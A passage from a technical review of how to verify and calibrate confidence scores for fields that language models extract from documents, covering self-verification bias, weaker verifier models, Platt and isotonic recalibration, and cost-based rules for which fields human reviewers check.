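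Verification helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, because a model needs about the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it. Structured outputs include both kinds of task. A verifier can easily compare a copied invoice number with the source, but checking a category that depends on medical terminology is closer to answering a factual question.

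*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models favour their own errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged answers in a fresh call. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five, without being told which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the verifier's own, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. For a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors, those ratios correspond to accepting about 78% to 93% of its own.

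The models weren't told whose answers they were judging, so favoring answers labeled as their own can't explain the result. They probably repeated their original mistakes. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. This weakens the case for extracting fields a second time with the same model and comparing the results. A second extraction avoids influence from the proposed value, but the comparison can't catch a mistake the model makes both times.

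Reading a medical image is much harder than reading a typed invoice, so these rates are too pessimistic for most extraction tasks. They are more relevant to poor scans and fields that need expert interpretation.

### When the verifier is weaker than the generator

A company may want a cheap model to check an expensive one, as GPT-4.1-mini checked GPT-5 in Goh and Mueller's tests. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this on very difficult material, recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions, and mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. Various models then judged each step.

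Pandit and colleagues report two averages of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught. The shares below follow from those averages, on the assumption that each verifier was better at accepting correct steps than at catching wrong ones:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 62% |
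| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 approved nearly everything. It is the larger version of CONSTRUCT's verifier and, unlike the other three models, doesn't reason before it answers. GPT-5-mini is a small model but still caught two thirds of the errors, so a verifier can be useful even if it is cheaper than the generator.

GPT-4.1-mini was much more useful in Goh and Mueller's tests than one would expect from these numbers. Checking a date against a sentence takes far less skill than checking a proof, so a weak verifier can find a strong generator's copying mistakes. As generators improve, though, a larger share of the remaining errors will involve calculation or interpretation. A developer who upgrades the generator should therefore retest the verifier on the new generator's errors.

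### Testing a second model and quoted evidence

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them. One review by the same model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. Both pairs used the same number of calls, so extra calls don't explain the gain.

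The gain may have come from a better reviewer. The pair of different models did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer, did no better than Claude checking its own work. Song also lacks the raw outputs of the same-model reviews and excluded one run because its origin was uncertain. The result supports trying a second model of similar strength, but it is too uncertain to predict how much that would help on extracted fields.

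Requiring evidence lets reviewers go straight to the cited passage, but its effect on a verifier's accuracy is less certain. bin Javaid and colleagues compared prompts with and without citations for the generator, but didn't test the verifier without its citations. The generator's F1 was 0.780 with citations and 0.716 without, though with three runs of each prompt the difference could be chance (p = 0.079).

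A citation can also be wrong or irrelevant. Of the 14,098 passages that the chemistry generator cited, 3.5% didn't exist, mostly because it had copied labels from the example in its prompt. Software can detect missing passages, but a real passage that doesn't support the value is harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited page numbers to support entries that Stewart-Evans and colleagues had deliberately made wrong.

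Strict text matching also creates problems. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes software that checks a model's written claims against structured data. Three people rated 25 of its verdicts, and their majority verdict matched the software's on only half of the 24 items compared. In one case, the numbers were correct but failed an exact text comparison. In another, the model had cited no data, so the software had nothing to check and approved an unsupported phrase. Converting numbers and dates to a standard form before the comparison would prevent the first problem. For the second, the software should treat a missing citation as a failed check unless the field is empty.

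Jin and colleagues tested MirageCheck, a more demanding way to use evidence. The model first answers the original question again without seeing the proposed answer, then turns any disagreement into a narrow question about the image. A fresh call answers the narrow question without seeing either earlier answer, and a final call decides which of the two this new answer supports. On an invoice, a second extraction might give 1530.00 where the output has 1530.50. A fresh call would then be asked which digits follow the decimal point, and would answer from the document without being shown either total.

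MirageCheck accepted a share of wrong answers 14.6 percentage points lower than the best method that only hid the proposed answer. All the calls used the same model, so the improvement came from the procedure.

The test also rejects some correct answers. In a preliminary version, asking the narrow question rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. This was worthwhile because the medical models made many mistakes, so the test caught 2,809 errors while rejecting 1,064 correct answers. If only 1% of accepted fields were wrong, the same rates would reject about 2 wrong fields and 120 correct ones in every 1,000. The rejection rate for correct fields will probably be lower on clear text than on medical images, but a developer would need to measure it before adding this step to a generator that is already right most of the time.

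## Can the scores be read as probabilities, and what should people review?

A field that scores 0.9 is not necessarily 90% likely to be correct. Goh and Mueller write that they focus on detecting errors, not calibration, which is partly why they call their numbers trustworthiness scores instead of confidence scores. But a company deciding which fields to check needs to know how often fields with a given score are wrong. The simplest case is a single flag-first call, which produces only two scores, α and β.

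### Where α and β matter

Let *t* be the share of wrong fields that the verifier flags and *f* the share of correct fields that it flags. The earlier formula for flags gives an AUROC of ½ × (1 + *t* − *f*), whatever the values of α and β. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same quantity for choosing between judges, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. For the same reason, a reviewer can't use it to work out how likely a flagged field is to be wrong.

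The values of α and β do matter in CONSTRUCT's average of four answers. One flag lowers a field's score by 0.2, the same amount as an 80-point drop in the 100-point numeric rating.

### How likely is a flagged field to be wrong?

The answer depends on the error rate *e*, the share of all fields that are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the calibrated values are:

α = share of flagged fields that are correct = (1 − e)f ÷ [(1 − e)f + et]

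β = share of unflagged fields that are correct = (1 − e)(1 − f) ÷ [(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − t)]

Goh and Mueller don't report *t* and *f*, so suppose the verifier flags 70% of wrong fields and 5% of correct ones. If 3% of 1,000 fields are wrong, it flags 21 of the 30 wrong fields and about 49 of the 970 correct ones, so most of the flagged fields are correct. If 25% are wrong, it flags 175 of the 250 wrong fields and about 38 of the 750 correct ones.

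| | 3% of fields wrong | 25% of fields wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged fields that are correct (α) | 70% | 18% |
| Unflagged fields that are correct (β) | 99% | 90% |
| ECE if α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.020 |
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.825 |

CONSTRUCT's fixed values of 0.1 and 0.9 are roughly right at a 25% error rate but badly wrong at 3%. Both rates are realistic, since field error rates in Goh and Mueller's benchmark ranged from 2.1% for GPT-5 on personal data to 25% for GPT-4.1-mini on insurance claims.

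The same calculation is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a field is wrong by *t*/*f*, which is 14 here, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*), or 0.32. If both of CONSTRUCT's flag-first calls flag a field and their mistakes are independent, the odds are multiplied by 196. At a 3% error rate, the field is then 86% likely to be wrong. If the second call always repeats the first, the probability stays at 30%, the same as with one flag. The actual probability is probably between these two figures, because both calls use the same model but with different prompts.

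### Estimating the two values

A developer can estimate α and β without Bayes' rule by checking a random sample of flagged fields and another of unflagged ones, then counting how many in each are correct. The samples can be any size, so the developer can check equal numbers of flagged and unflagged fields even if flags are rare.

Estimating *t* and *f* takes more work because the developer has to know which fields are wrong before counting the flags. At a 3% error rate, a random sample needs about 3,300 fields to include 100 wrong ones. Inserting errors takes less work, but the estimate of *t* will probably be too high because inserted errors tend to be easier to find. Inserted errors also can't be used to estimate the error rate. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a model that screens work and passes suspect pieces to a larger model for review, likewise says that the share of work that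 needs correction has to be estimated from natural traffic.

A hundred flagged fields are usually enough to estimate α. If 70 are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, which easily rules out the default of 10%. Estimating β may require distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% one, which takes many more labeled fields. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) stresses that a sample without errors doesn't prove that there are none. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of unflagged fields are wrong, a developer has to check 149 of them and find no errors. If one is wrong, the developer has to check about 240 in total. When the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 149 will be free of errors less than a quarter of the time, so it is safer to plan for a larger sample. Ten errors in 1,000 fields would give an upper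 limit of about 1.7% on the error rate.

These figures assume that the fields are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier may not be independent, and the same is true of fields from one document. Checking one field in each of 300 documents therefore gives more information than checking 50 fields in each of six.

### Recalibrating scores with many values

CONSTRUCT's averaged scores take too many values to count each one separately. Instead, a developer can fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

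log-odds of being correct = a × log-odds of the score + b

The log-odds of a score *s* are ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). For the flags above, *a* is 0.86 at both error rates, while *b* is 2.73 at a 3% error rate and 0.36 at 25%. A change in the error rate alone shifts every field's log-odds by the same amount, so it changes only *b*. If a developer's documents become harder but *t* and *f* stay the same, the developer could keep *a* and re-estimate *b* from a small sample.

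A simpler method, temperature scaling, fits *a* and leaves *b* at zero. It cannot move a score across 0.5, so it could not raise a flagged field's 0.1 to 0.70. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves a related limit for overconfident models. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of a set of science questions correctly but stated high confidence. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

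Isotonic regression, which reduced Kumar's calibration error without much effect on the ranking, uses the accuracy observed at each score instead of assuming a particular curve. It merges neighbouring scores whenever accuracy falls as the score rises. Suppose a developer has ten labelled fields at each of the scores 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, of which 6, 5 and 10 are correct. Isotonic regression gives the first two scores a shared probability of 55% and the third a probability of 100%. Ten fields are far too few to justify 100%, and the shared probability no longer shows whether to check the fields scored 0.55 or those scored 0.75 first. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all.

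Most comparisons favour Platt scaling when labels are scarce. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that isotonic regression tends to overfit small datasets. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling gave a lower ECE than isotonic regression in all four combinations of model and dataset shown, for example 0.008 against 0.075. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) found that smooth curves did better than methods that sort scores into bins, based on nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. But *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that, on maths questions, isotonic regression often reduced calibration error the most.

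That study found a substantial improvement with only 50 labelled examples. For a model that chooses from a list of options, Khan and Misri (2026) report in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* that temperature scaling needed about 10 labelled items per group of similar questions, Platt scaling 20 and isotonic regression 80. Kumar suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough for a new kind of document, but this may be a mistake, because the test used five-fold cross-validation on 828 receipt fields, which normally means fitting on about 660 and testing on about 165.

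Khan and Misri also show why applying one correction to all items can worsen calibration. Their model was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall ECE was only 0.073, although the average across groups was 0.143. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173. Calibration could also differ between date and free-text fields, or between filled and empty ones, so a developer with enough labels should check it separately for each type of field.

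Some products offer calibration. Cleanlab's tutorial *Add custom evaluation criteria for LLM outputs and calibrate trustworthiness scores* shows how to use a tool that fits scores to people's ratings. In its example, which also adds a score for conciseness, the rank correlation with the ratings rises from 0.58 to 0.72. But the tutorial measures this on the data used for fitting, and it advises using separate data in practice. Rank correlation also can't show whether answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

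Box describes the field scores in its extraction product as approximate probabilities, so that 0.875 means an 87.5% chance that the value is correct. The software runs the same extraction through a model several times and bases each score on how often the answers agree. A misreading that the model repeats every time will therefore still get a high score. Box recommends that customers validate their thresholds on their own types of document, which is necessary even if the scores were well calibrated on the documents Box used.

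### Which fields are worth a check?

A field is worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of a check. If an error costs 50 times as much as a check, fields with more than a 1/50, or 2%, chance of being wrong are worth reviewing. At a 3% error rate, about 1% of unflagged fields are wrong, so reviewers can skip them. At a 25% error rate, 9.5% of unflagged fields are wrong, so every field needs a check.

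The table shows the total cost per 1,000 fields, measured in checks and assuming that reviewers correct every error they see:

| Policy | 3% of fields wrong | 25% of fields wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 1,500 | 12,500 |
| Review flagged fields | 520 | 3,963 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At the 3% rate, reviewing the flagged fields takes 70 checks and leaves 9 errors, which cost as much as 450 checks, for a total of 520. A company that took CONSTRUCT's 0.9 literally would assume that 10% of unflagged fields were wrong and review everything, at almost twice the cost. At the 25% rate, the verifier would have to catch about 94% of errors, with the same false alarms, before reviewers could skip the unflagged fields.

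Which verifier is better can also depend on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to check an extra item. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations. One flags 196 items and catches 63 violations, while the other flags 116 and catches 47. They prefer the first because it has the higher balanced accuracy, which suits their purpose of comparing models. In a review queue, the first judge would catch 16 more violations but require 80 more checks, so it is the better choice only if missing a violation is worse than doing five extra checks.

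*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer follows this kind of rule when it checks drafts of companies' financial figures. The prompt gave 27 minutes as the time needed for a full check and 10 hours as the time lost to a missed error, so a full check saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything, and the reviews switched from one to the other near that break-even rate. At a stated error rate of 5%, 54% of the reviews checked every line.

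Reviewers also make mistakes, so Lonkar's version of the rule raises the threshold by the share of reviewed fields that are still wrong. If that share is 1%, a field is worth checking only when its chance of error exceeds 3%, not 2%. To measure the share, Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers accept a wrong value and how often they change a correct one.

A backlog raises the threshold further, because checking a fairly safe field delays more urgent work. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay among the downsides of a check. As the queue grows, reviewers should skip more items and spend less time on the rest.

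Errors also cost more in some fields than in others. A wrong bank account number can send a payment to a stranger, while a wrong description may do no harm. If a wrong account number costs as much as 500 reviews and a wrong description as much as 2, an account number with a 1% chance of error is worth reviewing (0.01 × 500 = 5), but a description with a 30% chance is not (0.3 × 2 = 0.6). Lonkar therefore recommends separate error limits for critical fields, so that good results elsewhere can't hide mistakes in amounts or identifiers.

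### Fixed budgets and tied scores

Many teams have time for only a fixed number of checks a day. If all errors are equally harmful, they can start with the lowest scores and don't need probabilities. This suits CONSTRUCT, which aims to rank errors well. If some errors are more harmful than others, the team should rank fields by the expected loss a check would prevent, divided by the time it takes. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared this kind of ranking with one based only on the chance of error. When reviewers could check 20% of the items, the two rankings left nearly the same share of wrong answers unreviewed. The loss-based ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

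Goh and Mueller describe teams that handle 1–5% of cases manually and automate the rest. Their benchmark shows that this works only if the generator is very accurate. GPT-5 did best on the data-table documents, but 24% of its outputs there still had at least one error. Even with a perfect ranking, reviewing the lowest-scoring 5% of those documents would leave at least 19% of them wrong.

Tied scores make it harder to decide what to review when a team can check only a fixed number of fields. At a 3% error rate, a single flag-first call gives about 70 of 1,000 fields the same low score. A team that can check only 40 of them would find about 12 of the 30 errors by choosing at random. If the software lists tied fields in schema order, reviewers may never reach the last ones. It is better to start with the fields where an error would do the most harm and order the rest at random.

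Averaging several calls reduces ties but doesn't remove them. All ten correct fields printed in Goh and Mueller's appendix score 0.95, and verifiers tend to give round numbers. Repeated extraction also produces ties. Kumar points out that five yes-or-no comparisons allow only six different scores.

Ties also complicate precision among the K lowest-scored fields, where K is the number of errors. With one flag and random tie-breaking, precision is 30% at a 3% error rate and 71% at a 25% error rate, even though the verifier and its AUROC are the same. Precision figures are therefore hard to compare unless the error rates are similar and the researchers explain how they broke ties.

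For long schemas, teams should review flagged fields instead of whole documents. A document with 56 fields and independent errors at the 3% rate would have about four flags on average, and only 2% of such documents would have none. Reviewing every document with a flag would therefore mean reviewing nearly all of them. Even the documents without flags would have a 42% chance of containing an error, because each of the 56 fields still has a small chance of being wrong.

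### Auditing the fields that nobody reviews

If reviewers see only flagged fields, they can't tell how many errors the verifier misses, so a company should also check a random sample of unflagged fields. Checking only the lowest-scored unflagged fields would make the verifier look worse than it is.

A company can use the labels from audits and ordinary reviews to recalibrate the scores, but only if it weights each label by the number of fields it represents. Suppose the company processes 10,000 fields, of which 3% are wrong. It reviews all 695 flagged fields and finds 210 errors, then audits 2% of the unflagged ones, or 186 fields, and finds two. Without weights, the estimated error rate is 212 ÷ 881, or 24%. Each audited field represents 50 unflagged ones, so its label should count 50 times. The weighted estimate is (210 + 2 × 50) ÷ 10,000, or 3.1%.

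A developer might hope to track the error rate from the number of flags alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for imperfect tests, which for flags becomes:

e = (share of fields flagged − f) ÷ (t − f)

With 6.95% of fields flagged, the estimated error rate is (0.0695 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65, or 3%. If the true *f* is 6% instead of 5%, the estimate falls to 1.5%. Getting the error rate to within one percentage point this way would take about 4,000 fields labelled as correct to measure *f*, while checking a random sample of about 1,100 fields gives the same precision directly. The correction is more useful when errors are common. At low error rates, a sudden rise in flags is a good reason for an audit, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the number of errors.

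Testing many thresholds on the same labels also requires a larger sample, because one threshold may look safe by luck. Shen corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false guarantee by the number of thresholds tested. With 20 thresholds, a developer would need about 300 error-free fields instead of 149 to show that fewer than 2% are wrong. Shen used 200 labelled questions per task and a much looser limit of 20% errors, but only 3 of 22 combinations of model and task passed. None passed at 10%, although one model's accepted answers on the science questions were wrong only 8.1% of the time.

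### Rechecking after a model change

A new generator can change both the error rate and how many of its errors the verifier catches. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judge mark biology answers from two models. The judge's *t* − *f* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, which the formula for flags converts to AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.55. A second judge showed a similar gap. On maths questions, the differences were small enough to be chance.

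Upgrading the generator can therefore leave as many undetected errors as before. Suppose a new generator halves the error rate from 3% to 1.5%, but its errors are subtler and the verifier catches only 40% of them instead of 70%. Nine wrong fields in every 1,000 would still get through. Reviewers would see an improvement, because only 11% of flagged fields would be wrong, down from 30%. Only a new audit of unflagged fields would show that the number of missed errors had not changed.
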